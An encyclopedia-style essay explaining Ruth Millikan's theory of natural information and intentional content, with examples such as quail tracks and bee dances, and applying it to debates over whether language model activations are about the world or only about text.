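# Ruth Millikan's "Varieties of Meaning" and natural information in neural networks

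## The book and its account of natural information

*Varieties of Meaning* is a book by the American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan about the several things people call "meaning" and how some of them grow out of others. Black clouds mean rain, and so does the sentence "it is raining", but anyone can say the sentence on a dry day. Millikan calls what the clouds carry natural information. One thing carries natural information about another because the two are connected in the world, and this information cannot be false. Philosophers of artificial intelligence are interested in the idea because they want to know whether the numbers a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes when it processes a sentence about rain carry information about rain or only about sentences.

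Millikan spent most of her career at the University of Connecticut and first set out her theory of meaning in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In 2002 the French research council, the CNRS, gave her its Jean Nicod Prize (Millikan, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2019). Her prize lectures in Paris became *Varieties of Meaning*, which MIT Press published in 2004, though nearly half of the text was not in the lectures. Raiskums (2005) reviews its nineteen chapters one by one. The book's four parts cover, in order, purposes (of people, their reflexes, and cultural items such as words); natural signs and signs that can be false; language; and the representations inside animals and people. Chapters 3 and 4 give the account of natural information, an earlier version of which appeared in Millikan's *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000).

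A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. In ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input, so it varies from sentence to sentence. In pre-training, the first stage, developers have the model predict the next piece of text over vast amounts of writing and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning comes later and rewards particular kinds of answer, such as helpful or correct ones. A text-only model has no sensors to detect rain. Any connection between its weights and the weather comes through text, which is why some people doubt that its activations have anything to do with weather at all. Millikan wrote the book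 well before such systems existed, so those who describe them in her terms are extending her theory.

### Dretske's requirement

Millikan starts from *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), in which the philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known definition of natural information. In symbols, A carries the information that B just in case

P(B | A) = 1, while without A the probability of B is less than 1.

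On Dretske's account, smoke on the horizon carries the information that there is a fire only if, given the smoke, a fire is certain. This certainty must rest on a law of nature, but it can depend on background conditions, which Dretske called channel conditions. For example, a doorbell's ring can guarantee that there is a visitor only if the wiring works properly.

Almost nothing an animal meets comes with a guarantee like that. The philosopher Stegmann says in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* that many critics, including Millikan, made this point. Kiritani (2008) gives two of the standard cases in *Proper Names and Local Information*: a broken fuel gauge can point to "full" when the tank is empty, and pheasants may leave the same tracks as quail. If only perfect signs carried information, animals could learn almost nothing from signs, yet they plainly learn a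 great deal. Millikan also objected that laws of nature concern kinds of things. There is no law about your mother in particular, so on Dretske's definition her face could not carry the information that she has just walked in.

Experiments on conditioning support Millikan's view that natural information doesn't require certainty. Stegmann describes work by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, who played tones to rats and gave them electric shocks. When a shock came with 40% of the tones and never without one, the rats associated the two as strongly as rats ever do. At 20%, the association was still close to that strength. When the chance of a shock was 20% with or without the tone, the rats hardly associated them. So a rat can learn to expect a shock from a tone that comes with one only 20% of the time, as long as shocks are more likely with the tone than without it.

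### Signs that recur within a domain

In a passage that Stegmann quotes, Millikan defines one thing as a natural sign of another if a learner can find out about the second from the first "by tracking in thought a connection that exists in nature". The resulting belief must be true because of that connection. In a review of *Varieties of Meaning*, Trakakis gives the example of red spots on Tommy's face, which mean measles only if Tommy does have measles. If he does, someone who infers measles from the spots is right because of the link between spots and disease rather than by luck.

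Animals rely mostly on what Millikan calls locally recurrent natural signs. The connection between such a sign and what it signifies recurs for a reason within a limited region of space and time. The sign's natural domain is the region in which that reason continues to hold. An animal that happens to spend its life inside the domain can use the sign without knowing the domain's boundaries.

Tracks in the woods are Millikan's example. The counts below are invented, to show how the idea works.

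| | Tracks | Made by quail | Made by pheasants | Share made by quail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East wood | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| West wood | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Both together | 200 | 95 | 105 | 47.5% |

The pooled figure of 47.5% is wrong for both woods. A hunter who relied on it would be too hesitant in the east and waste the day in the west. For Millikan, the tracks in the east wood are signs of quail, apart from the odd five discussed below, while identically shaped tracks in the west wood are signs of pheasants.

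The reason for the correlation should settle where the domain ends, because that reason is what makes past cases bear on future ones. Quail live and breed in the east wood, their feet keep their shape, and pheasants seldom cross over from the west, so last week's tracks are some guide to this week's. A run of coincidences would give no grounds for expecting the next track to be like the last. If the domain were instead the tracks a fox would be inclined to follow, it would be hard to say what the fox would do in woods it has never entered. If the boundary were drawn around whichever tracks gave the best percentage, that percentage would be worthless as a guide to the next track.

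This also readmits natural information about individuals. People's faces change slowly, which is a good reason why the face that went with your mother last year still goes with her now. The domain is small, perhaps one family and its neighbours over a few decades, but the definition doesn't require a large one.

A sign and what it signifies also need not cause one another. Some marine bacteria steer by the Earth's magnetic field, which in the northern hemisphere slopes downward toward magnetic north. Following it down leads them to oxygen-poor water, although the field and the water don't affect each other. Stegmann presents this as Millikan's example of two independent courses of events that run in parallel, and Millikan counts a stable parallel as a sufficient connection. The domain ends at the equator, beyond which the same magnetic cue would lead the bacteria up instead of down.

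Millikan sets no percentage for how strong the correlation must be. It has to be "strong enough to have actually influenced sign use", whether through natural selection or through learning. A rustle that comes from a predator one time in fifty may be well worth heeding, because ignoring a predator is so dangerous. Stegmann points to the past tense in her phrase. Read literally, it implies that a correlation no creature has yet exploited carries no local information, however strong it is. Information then becomes a relation among a sign, a thing signified and a user with a certain history, so it is a little misleading to describe it as something already in the world for animals to find. He also notes that Millikan never says whether she means how often two things occur together or how much one raises the probability of the other. Rescorla's results with rats suggest that it should be the second,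 since the tone and the shock still coincided 20% of the time in the condition where the rats learned almost nothing.

Chapter 4 adds two features that philosophers usually associate with language, productivity and embedding. Natural signs are productive because they have aspects that can vary, and what they signify varies with them. On a fuel gauge, the needle's position shows how much fuel there is, and the car the gauge is in determines which car's fuel it is. An animal that can read one such sign can read others it has never encountered. Embedding lets signs form chains. The pattern that light from a track makes on the retina is a sign of the track, and the track is a sign of quail, so the pattern is also a sign of quail. Trakakis mentions that a photograph of the track would be another sign of a sign.

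Each link in a chain has its own domain, and the chain is reliable only where those domains overlap. Each imperfect link also makes the chain less reliable. Suppose that 95% of retinal patterns of a certain sort come from tracks, that quail made 95% of the tracks, and that the tracks a walker sees are a fair sample. Then about 90% of the patterns come from quail tracks (0.95 × 0.95). With ten such links, the figure would fall to about 60%.

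Sentences can be links in the chain too. In chapter 10, *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, Millikan argues that when a speaker says something true in the normal way, without confusion or lying, the words are themselves a locally recurrent natural sign of what they are about. People arrive at "it is raining" by different routes, such as looking out of the window, hearing it on the roof or being told by a neighbour. The words are still a natural sign, on her view, because they keep coinciding with the same sort of weather, and not by accident. This is probably the part of the book that bears most directly on language models, whose training text consists of sentences, many of them true. Whether the chain from rain to sentence continues into a model's activations is disputed.

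### The five odd tracks

Pheasants made five of the 100 tracks in the east wood, and these look like the 95 made by quail. According to Stegmann, who cites both the 2000 and the 2004 books, Millikan holds that the five carry no information about quail, because a sign counts only if it is connected with the thing it signifies in the usual way. Bar-On's *Summary Notes*, which Millikan lightly edited, gives the same rule in more detail for her later book *Beyond Concepts*. There has to be an actual quail, and the track has to match it for the same reason that the correlation continues more generally. A pheasant's track would therefore not count even if there happened to be a quail in the bush beside it.

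This is why natural information is never false. A hunter who follows one of the five tracks makes a mistake, but the track did not carry false information.

Stegmann thinks this answer undermines Millikan's theory. If a track carries information because its type correlates imperfectly with quail, then all 100 tracks should carry it, since they all belong to that type. Picking out the 95 requires something besides correlation. That seems right, but it does less damage than it might appear to, because Millikan had already required in 2000, in a passage Kiritani quotes, that each instance be connected with what it represents "in a way that recurs". On this reading, the correlation explains why tracks are useful to a hunter, and the individual connection explains why a particular track is a sign of quail. Millikan does have to accept that statistics alone are not enough to identify natural information.

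Other philosophers define natural information statistically. For Nicholas Shea, one thing carries information about another if, within some domain and for a common natural reason, it makes the other more likely. If the tracks in the east wood meet that condition, all 100 of them carry information about quail, five of them falsely, so natural information is no longer distinguished by always being true. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini avoid this by holding that each track carries only the information that there is *probably* a quail, which is true even of the five. The choice of account matters for neural networks. A reliable correlation between an activation and rain would come close to satisfying either of these accounts, but Millikan's would still require asking how the particular activation came about.

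### Which cases to count

The table counts tracks by wood, but one could also count them across the whole county, in the east wood in spring, or along the edge where the pheasants come across, and each choice would give a different percentage. This is the reference-class problem, and it arises for every claim that one thing makes another probable. Millikan's solution in 2004 was to choose the class according to the reason for the correlation.

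That works only if the reason is left vague. The shape of a quail's foot explains the tracks, but quail have the same feet wherever they live, with or without pheasants nearby. To stop the domain at the edge of the east wood, one has to make the scarcity of pheasants part of the reason. But one could then also add the habits of the few pheasants that do stray in, which would shrink the domain further and raise the percentage. Causes are nested, and nothing in nature singles out one of them as the reason.

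Millikan herself was dissatisfied with the account. In a 2007 reply to Shea, she conceded that chapters 3 and 4 had put the matter "only in a confusing way". Stegmann reports that she modified the idea of local information and eventually distanced herself from it, partly because of concerns about reference classes and partly because it excluded singular events.

Kenneth Taylor, another philosopher to whom Millikan replied that year, doubted that locally recurrent signs could play the large role she gives them. On her theory, the signs that can be false are, when all goes normally, natural signs of this kind. Taylor suspected that locality was meant to solve the disjunction problem, an old difficulty for theories that build meaning out of correlation. If quail and pheasants both leave the track, such a theory must explain why it signifies quail and not quail-or-pheasant. The invented figures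 suggest that restricting the domain to the east wood, where pheasants are rare, does not help much. Quail made 95% of the tracks there, but quail or pheasants made 100%, so if strength of correlation decides what a track signifies, it signifies quail-or-pheasant even inside the domain.

Millikan could answer that the two are compatible, since a track can be a sign of quail, of some bird, and of soft ground all at once. This seems like a good answer for natural information, but it postpones the difficulty. A sign that can be false must be about something definite, and locality does not determine what that is. In Millikan's theory, functions determine what such a sign is about.

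### Information for an interpreter

To repair her account of natural information, Millikan brought the interpreter into it. *Natural Signs* (Millikan 2012) treats natural information as an affordance, an opportunity that the surroundings offer to a given creature, as a twig offers a perch to a sparrow but not to a cow. Natural information therefore exists only relative to the kind of creature that reads the sign. Millikan claims that this solves the reference-class problem and allows for both signs of individuals and signs that involve no correlation.

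On this solution, a track would be a 95% sign of quail for a fox that never leaves the east wood. For a fox that roams both woods and cannot tell them apart, the pooled figure of 47.5% would be right after all, provided that it meets as many tracks in one as in the other. A fox that can smell which wood it is in would have two separate signs.

*Beyond Concepts* (2017) contains the fuller version and introduces the word "infosign" for any sign that carries natural information, including true sentences. An infosign is always a particular thing in a particular place. The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a bark, which is a reliable sign of a dog if it comes from a house and of a coyote if it comes from the plains of New Mexico. Black clouds that bring snow are infosigns of snow, even if similar clouds usually bring something else. By the same reasoning, the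 five odd tracks could be infosigns of pheasants if pheasants leave such tracks regularly enough and for a reason.

As Bar-On summarizes the book, something can be a sign for an animal only if the animal lives where the correlation holds, can recognize the sign's form, and comes across enough examples. The animal must also be able to read any other signs that mark the edges of the relevant class. Millikan compares signs to food. Grass is food for a cow but not for a cat, though it is there before anything eats it. The comparison is helpful, but it means that one can no longer ask whether a thing carries information without saying for whom. Even specifying human beings does not settle much, since people pool their observations and nobody can say in advance which correlations they will learn to use. Bar-On accordingly describes natural information as remaining "an open and pragmatic notion".

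An activation in a language model could have several interpreters. The later layers compute with it, a user reads the output text, and a researcher can measure it directly. It might carry information about rain for one of these and not for another. Millikan allows for something similar inside animals. In Bar-On's summary, an animal's perceptual systems may produce a good deal of natural information that its cognitive system cannot recognize or use. If activations are like that, a researcher with the right instrument could learn about the weather from them even if nothing in the model used the connection.

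## How a sign comes to have content that can be false

A pheasant's track carries no false information about quail, but a bee's dance can send other bees to an empty field, and a person can say "it is raining" on a dry day. The dance and the sentence are intentional signs, made by a system whose function is to make signs for a user. Their intentional content is what they represent as the case, or as something to bring about, and it stays the same whether or not the world matches it.

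False content has long puzzled philosophers, because a false belief seems to stand in a relation to a fact that doesn't exist. In the nineteenth century, Franz Brentano took that relation to be what sets minds apart from everything else. Millikan, in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, replies that any purpose can go unfulfilled. The purpose of the eye-blink reflex is to keep out sand, even when sand gets in. A blink isn't about sand, so a purpose alone doesn't give something content, but Millikan thinks purposes explain how content can fail to match the world.

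### Proper functions

A thing's proper function is the effect that explains why selection preserved things of its kind, or why people or animals kept copying them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it, unlike the noise, kept animals alive to have offspring with hearts. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, since its function depends on what earlier hearts did. Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, calls this an etiological conception of function, meaning one based on causal history.

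Things can fail at their functions most of the time. Millikan points out that predators eat most small animals despite their camouflage. The camouflage is still for hiding them, because it worked often enough to spread. A child's teasing likewise persists even if the parents seldom give in.

Behaviour can also acquire a function through trial and error, and tools and customs can acquire one by being copied. Even something new can have a function if the mechanism that made it has one. Jacob's example is a chameleon whose skin changes to match its background. No chameleon may ever have sat against exactly this background before, but the mechanism's function is to match whatever background there is. The chameleon's present colour therefore has the derived function of hiding it against this one.

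Since functions depend on history, an exact duplicate of an animal that formed by chance would have none, and its brain states would be about nothing. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, counts this among the most serious objections to theories like Millikan's. A common alternative defines a part's function as what it contributes to the larger system. But a heart that cannot pump contributes nothing, so under this definition it is hard to count the heart as malfunctioning, and Millikan needs malfunction to explain error.

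### Producers and consumers

Millikan also requires that a sign have one system that produces it and another that consumes, or uses, it. Selection or learning must have fitted the two to cooperate. One of her standard examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), is the beaver that slaps its tail on the water when it senses danger. That beaver is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system sends a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue responds to that signal.

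A sign's consumers exist today because their response to such signs sometimes had a certain effect in the past. The sign's content is the condition, specific to that sign, that had to hold for the response to have that effect. Diving saved beavers' lives when there was danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger here now. It would mean this even if most splashes were false alarms.

By the same reasoning, the frog's signal means that there is food here now, because food kept earlier frogs alive. Karen Neander, who developed a rival theory based on functions, holds that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. If a frog snaps at a moving speck of dirt, its signal is false according to Millikan and true according to Neander.

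Paul Pietroski illustrated the difference with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets them see red and enjoy it, so each morning they climb a hill to look at red things. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because climbing the hill kept the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means that there are no snorf that way, though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would willingly approach a group of snorf that were carrying a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that a state need not be caused by what it represents. Being nutritious is invisible, so it could not cause a tortoise's perception of food, yet the tortoise can surely represent food.

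### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar flies home and performs a waggle dance. Suppose that a dance straight up the comb with three waggles sends the watching bees about 150 metres toward the sun. The dancer is the producer and the watchers are the consumers. Such flights helped hives survive because they led to nectar often enough. The content of the dance is therefore that there is nectar about 150 metres away toward the sun. The dance is also an instruction to fly there. Millikan calls signs that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations, and takes them to be the most primitive kind.

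Now suppose hail strips the flowers while the dancer is on its way home. The watchers fly 150 metres and find nothing. The dance was false, but its content hasn't changed, since that depends on what made such flights worthwhile in the past. The dance represents that there is nectar at that spot now. It isn't a natural sign of that, though it may well be a natural sign that there was nectar there ten minutes ago.

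| | Natural information | Intentional content |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be false? | No | Yes |
| What fixes it? | A connection in the world between the sign and what it signifies | The condition under which the consumer's response paid off in the past |
| Does it need a user? | In the 2004 book, only in that the correlation must have influenced some creature's use of the sign | Yes, a consumer that selection or learning has fitted to the producer |
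| The dance after the hail | There was nectar there earlier | There is nectar there now |

None of this requires the bees to understand the dance. Millikan notes that the dancers return to the nectar by the roundabout route they took to find it, while the bees that watched the dance fly straight there.

Dances also belong to a system. If each waggle stands for 50 metres and the dance's angle to the vertical stands for the angle from the direction of the sun, then four waggles at 84 degrees mean a place 200 metres away, 84 degrees from the direction of the sun. That dance has content even if no bee has ever performed it, because selection favoured a general way of responding to dances rather than a list of separate responses. Millikan calls the rule that pairs dances with places a mapping rule.

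In the 2004 book, Millikan treats this mapping as the basic relation between a sign and what it represents. Functions explain only how signs can fail to represent, so she calls theories based on them "piggyback theories", which need a separate account of correct representation. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, objects that mappings are too easy to find. Five dances can be paired one-to-one with five distances in 120 ways, and all 120 mappings exist mathematically. Only the bees' use of the dances singles one out. If bees had evolved to fly 100 metres after three waggles, and had found nectar there often enough, three waggles would have meant 100 metres. Shea concludes that the functions alone fix content and that the mapping is a result. This seems right, and Shea quotes a 2003 passage in which Millikan herself says that how consumers use signs determines the mapping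 rule.

### Why carrying information is not a sign's function

Dretske's later theory allows for error in a seemingly simpler way. It holds that a representation is a state whose function is to carry information. Since things don't always perform their functions, such a state can fail to carry the information and so misrepresent.

Millikan argues that carrying information cannot be a sign's function. As Jacob presents the argument, whether a sign carries information depends on how it came about, whereas its function is an effect that explains why signs of that kind persist. How a sign came about can't be one of its own effects, so carrying information can't be its function. For example, a bee's dance can send other bees to a field, but it can't cause the dance to have resulted from nectar there.

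Neander answers that functions can include causes as well as effects. A visual system may have the function of going into a certain state in response to red, and responding is something the system does. This is plausible, but the function belongs to the system that produces the state. It doesn't show that the state itself has the function of having been caused by red.

Millikan instead argues that when producers and consumers do their jobs in their normal way, the signs they use are also natural signs of what they represent. By "normal" she means the way that explains their past success, which need not be the most common way. A heart can pump only if there is blood in it, but supplying the blood is not the heart's function. Similarly, a bee dance normally gets bees fed by matching the location of nectar, but the dance does not cause that match. In general, Millikan holds, whether a sign represents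 a fact depends on how it performs its functions, whatever they are.

Some bacteria swim along the Earth's magnetic field, which normally leads them down to oxygen-poor water. If someone holds a bar magnet over them, they swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. Dretske could not say whether their magnetic sense was then in error. The bacteria detect oxygen-poor water only by detecting the field's direction, so the sense could have the function of indicating either one, and it still indicated the field's direction correctly. On Millikan's theory, the bacteria's magnetic state represents oxygen-poor water, because swimming along the field kept earlier bacteria alive only when it led there. Near the magnet, the state is therefore false. A sign can thus represent something distant even though its producer can detect only something nearer.

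### Shea's proposal and Millikan's reply

People often explain success by truth, as when they say that the bees found nectar because the dance was true. Shea, developing a point made by Peter Godfrey-Smith, argued in *Consumers Need Information* (2007) that Millikan's theory makes this explanation nearly empty. If the content of a dance is by definition the condition under which the flights it guides succeed, then saying that a flight succeeded because the dance was true is a little like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

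Shea's remedy was to add a requirement on the input side. For a sign to mean that a condition holds, signs of its type must also carry information about that condition, which for Shea means that the condition is more likely when such a sign occurs. This information must also help to explain why the system evolved. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is nectar 150 metres toward the sun 70% of the time after a three-waggle dance and 2% of the time otherwise. The dance would then meet the statistical part of the requirement. Since this part isn't defined in terms of success, Shea thinks that truth can again explain why the bees found nectar.

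Millikan replied in 2007 that the truth of the representations behind a behaviour is enough to explain its success, without reference to natural information. The bees found nectar because the dance sent them 150 metres toward the sun and there was nectar there. How the dancer got the location right is a separate question. Millikan thinks the answer to it involves natural information, which she holds must be her locally recurrent kind rather than Shea's.

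Artiga defends Millikan on other grounds, arguing that the explanation isn't circular because the content of today's dance depends on the success of past flights and so doesn't guarantee that today's flight will succeed. Artiga also doubts that Shea's requirement would help. In the invented figures, the 70% belongs to three-waggle dances as a type, so the false ones carry the same information as the true ones. That shared information can hardly explain why bees succeed only with the true ones.

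Artiga also objects that a false dance that no bee has performed before has never correlated with nectar, so it would have no content on Shea's proposal. This objection is less persuasive, because Shea could apply the correlation requirement to the dance system as a whole.

Millikan's argument about explaining success seems stronger, but her answer to another objection suggests that information may still help to fix content. The objection is that a frog that eats an infected fly may die, so the frog's signal should mean "uninfected food". Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection, so the visual system cannot have the function of making signals that match that condition. On this answer, the information a producer can pick up limits what its sign can mean, which is closer to Shea's view than her 2007 reply suggests.

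### Sentences

Millikan applies the same theory to language, with speakers as producers and hearers as consumers. A convention, in her sense, is a pattern people reproduce because of precedent rather than because it works better than the alternatives. Hearers go on believing what people tell them because they have often gained true beliefs that way, and speakers go on making statements because hearers often believe them. Producing true beliefs is therefore a function of statements. A speaker's own purpose gives the words a further function, and in a lie the two functions conflict.

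On Millikan's view in *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, if a speaker sees rain and says "it is raining", the sentence is a natural sign of rain, but its content would be the same even if it were false. When a liar says the same sentence, it has the same content but carries no information about rain.

To understand a sentence, then, a hearer mainly has to track its domain, much as a hunter has to know which wood the tracks are in. This means recognizing which family of earlier uses the speaker's words come from. "Clear" belongs to one family when people talk about the sky and to another when they talk about an argument. Millikan even holds that hearers usually perceive the world through speech. In a passage that Jacob quotes, she says that rain sounds one way on a roof, another way on snow, and different again "when the medium of transmission is the English language".

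Jacob doubts that learning from what someone says is perception. Someone who hears that there is a cup on the table next door doesn't learn its shape or where it is in relation to them, and nobody can perceive that there is no greatest whole number. Hearers may also need to know what the speaker has in mind, since a person in Paris who says "it is raining" on the telephone may be talking about Chicago. These objections are stronger against the comparison with perception than against the claim that true sentences are natural signs, because the hearer can learn about rain in Chicago from the call however they work out what the caller meant.

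More basically, Shea doubts whether words and sentences have selected functions of their own. A statement can serve both speaker and listener when they share a purpose, as they sometimes do, but it doesn't follow that selection acts on the words steadily enough to give them a purpose separate from their users' purposes. If Millikan is right, a sentence that nobody intended could still have content because of the history of its words. That content would need another source if words have no functions of their own.

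## Arguments on whether activations are about the world or only about text

On Millikan's account of chained signs, two steps could connect rain to an activation. Someone sees rain and truthfully writes "it is raining", which makes the sentence a natural sign of rain. When a model processes the sentence, one of its layers computes an activation that regularly occurs with sentences of that kind. If the two connections hold in overlapping domains, the activation is a natural sign of rain too, just as the pattern on a retina can be a sign of quail. This is an inference from Millikan's theory, since she does not appear to have commented publicly on language models.

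*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models learn which words go together, such as "Paris" and "capital", and that these are patterns in what people write about the world rather than patterns in the world. On Millikan's account, patterns in text can also carry information about the world, just as tracks in mud carry information about quail. Whether a pattern in text carries information about the weather, for example, depends on how people came to write the text.

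### The weather log

Suppose a model processes "it is raining" 1,000 times in a weather log and 1,000 times in novels. The figures are invented. For novels, the third column counts the times it happened to be raining where the novelist was writing.

| | "It is raining" | Raining at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather log | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Both together | 2,000 | 1,170 | 58.5% |

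If it rains a fifth of the time where the novelists live, rain is no more likely when they write these sentences than at any other time. The 200 matches are then coincidences, so for Millikan the sentences are not signs of rain, just as a pheasant's track is not a sign of the quail in a nearby bush.

An activation that occurred with all 2,000 sentences would go with rain 58.5% of the time, and the model would be like the fox that can't tell the two woods apart. But logs are full of dates and temperatures, and novels are full of conversation, so a model may well compute one activation for "it is raining" in logs and another for the same words in fiction. The log activation would then go with rain 97% of the time.

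Now suppose that one careless assistant wrote all 30 of the log's false entries and made the same typing mistake in each, and that some activation occurs only with that mistake. Whenever the activation occurs, the log contains the sentence, and 97% of such sentences in the log are true, but it is never raining. If the assistant is reliably wrong, the activation could even be a sign of dry weather. Multiplying the reliability of the links works only when the activation occurs with a fair sample of the sentences. A researcher who wants to show that an activation carries information about rain therefore has to compare it with the weather, or at least find out which sentences it occurs with and how people came to write them.

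### Words without their referents

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the more general problem that people very often use words when the things they refer to aren't there, as when they talk about what is past, future, possible, false, abstract or fictional. Williams was answering a reviewer's suggestion that a model's internal states might correlate with the word "coconut", which in turn correlates with the presence of coconuts.

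This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the word "rain" to be a sign of rain nearby. A follower of Millikan could reply that the sign is the whole sentence, including its tense and place names. "It rained in Lisbon on Tuesday" can be a sign of rain in Lisbon on Tuesday wherever the writer was, much as a fuel gauge is a sign of how much fuel is in one particular car. This covers absent and past things. False sentences are not natural signs, and fiction belongs to a different domain. A forecast can be a sign of tomorrow's rain if the clouds the forecaster sees today will also bring the rain. The right reply is much less clear for merely possible things, or for abstract ones such as justice.

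The reply also depends on the model telling domains apart, which is often hard to do from text. Historical novels contain many true sentences about Napoleon, and hoax websites imitate newspapers. Where nothing in the text separates true reports from the rest, an activation can be no more reliable than the pooled figure.

When a user asks a model for the capital of France, the model's answer is connected to France mostly through its weights. Training on thousands of sentences about Paris shaped those weights. The answer "Paris" could still be a natural sign, because true sentences about France helped to produce it in a way that recurs. If a model guesses an obscure mayor's name and happens to be right, its answer is true but carries no natural information about the mayor, because nothing connects the answer to the mayor.

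### The Vector Grounding Problem

Natural information is never false, so it can't explain how an activation could be wrong about the weather. For that, the activation would need content. The best-known argument that activations have content about the world is that of Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first circulated in 2023 and published in final form in February 2026. A vector is a list of numbers, such as an activation. The problem is whether a model's vectors and outputs can be about anything outside language, independently of the meaning that human readers give them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they can be if they meet two conditions:

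- They stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world.
- A history of selection has given them the function of carrying this information.

The connection between activations and the world may be indirect. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they have learned about it from others. They think language models are connected to the world in the same way, through what people have written.

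The selection requirement is harder to meet. During pre-training, a program calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the actual next word more probable, and adjusts the weight accordingly. This is more like learning through practice than natural selection, because there is no population of rival models from which the best survive. But Millikan allows that learning can give things functions. Fine-tuning is also often closer to trial and error, because the model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Even some critics of Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that training is a kind of selection.

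However, training preserves the weights. An activation lasts only while the model processes a particular input, so its function would have to be derived, like the function of the chameleon's colour. It might also have no function. The heart's thumping persists only because its pumping does, and an activation could likewise correlate with rain as a side effect of something else that was useful.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument relies mainly on fine-tuning. In their simplified example, human judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and training makes similar answers more probable. Internal states that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the facts. The model doesn't have to be right every time, just as Millikan's beavers can give many false alarms. A false answer is an error because the states that produced it were supposed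 to track the facts.

They argue more tentatively that pre-training could be enough in some areas. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing sentences. They think this is most likely where strict rules govern the text, as in records of board games.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively minor procedure, determined whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they weren't trying to explain why models are impressive, and that even simple animals have states with content. This is a fair answer, but most of a model's internal organization is already there before fine-tuning begins. If an activation would have survived regardless of the judges' choices, those choices don't explain why it persists, and it is hard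 to see how they could give it a function.

Chance duplicates are as much a problem for this argument as for Millikan's theory. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests Shea's less strictly evolutionary theory as a response, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the consequence for language models. If an untrained model's random weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two would give the same answers through the same activations, but only the trained model's activations would be about anything. A little further training would begin to give content to the untrained model's activations.

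### Facts or people's beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that content requires selection but argues that current models have trouble meeting this requirement. According to the paper, the activations of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects them toward the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgments of a model's answers, since judges can reward only what they believe to be true.

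The difference shows up when the judges are wrong. Suppose they all mistakenly believe, as many people do, that bats are blind. They will prefer the answer that bats are blind, and training will strengthen whatever activations led to it. The judges' belief explains the reward whether or not the belief is true, while the facts about bats explain it only when the judges know them.

But animals also learn from rewards that can mislead. A rat that gets sugar water by pressing a lever will press it more often, and it would do the same for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't feed it. One can still say the habit is for getting food, because sweet tastes came to be rewarding in animals whose sweet foods usually fed them. Similarly, developers reward the answers judges approve of because those answers are usually true. If the comparison holds, the activations are supposed to track the facts,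 and the answer about bats is an error even though the judges rewarded it.

The function would then come partly from the developers' purposes. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) goes further and defines function without reference to training history. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, whatever its training rewarded. A component that helps by carrying information about rain has the function of carrying it, even if no engineer knows the component exists. The paper compares this with Roman concrete, which resists seawater because of tiny mineral structures the Romans didn't know about.

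This view helps engineers explain why a model fails at the job they are using it for now. But it would also make an activation's content depend on what people want from the model. If a publisher used the same chatbot to write novels, an activation that had represented rain might no longer do so, although none of the weights had changed. The view therefore hardly seems to solve the original problem of how an activation could have content independently of human interpreters.

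### Borrowed connections

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a critique that appeared in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, Cojocariu objects that a language model gets its connection with the world from the people who judge it. A frog goes hungry when its eye misleads it, so the animal that has the signal is also harmed by the mistake. The people who judge a language model are in touch with the world, but the model only has to produce text that they approve of.

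It isn't obvious that having a separate judge matters. A breeder who keeps the dogs that find birds is also a separate judge, and the dogs' pointing may still be about birds. How well the breeder checks matters more, because if the breeder always mistook decoys for birds, the dogs might end up pointing at decoys.

Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A frog's signal is coupled to the fly, because it stops when the fly goes away. Fires are only causal ancestors of a model's weights, which they influenced through texts that people wrote long ago. Suppose settlers on Mars use a language model trained on Earth. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside without a suit would kill them, but the model may still suggest a walk outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model had been tracking texts all along.

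If someone took Millikan's bacteria across the equator, their magnetic state would be false, as it is near a magnet, but it would still be about oxygen-poor water. The model on Mars may likewise have left the domain in which its activations were reliable, and its advice about fresh air can be wrong only if it means something. The Mars case therefore doesn't show that the activations lacked content on Earth, though they may have lacked it for other reasons.

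Cojocariu's distinction is more useful for natural information. An activation that depends on old texts can be a sign of what the world was like when people wrote them, but it can be a sign that it is raining now only if something about the current weather reaches the model.

### Rewards without human judges

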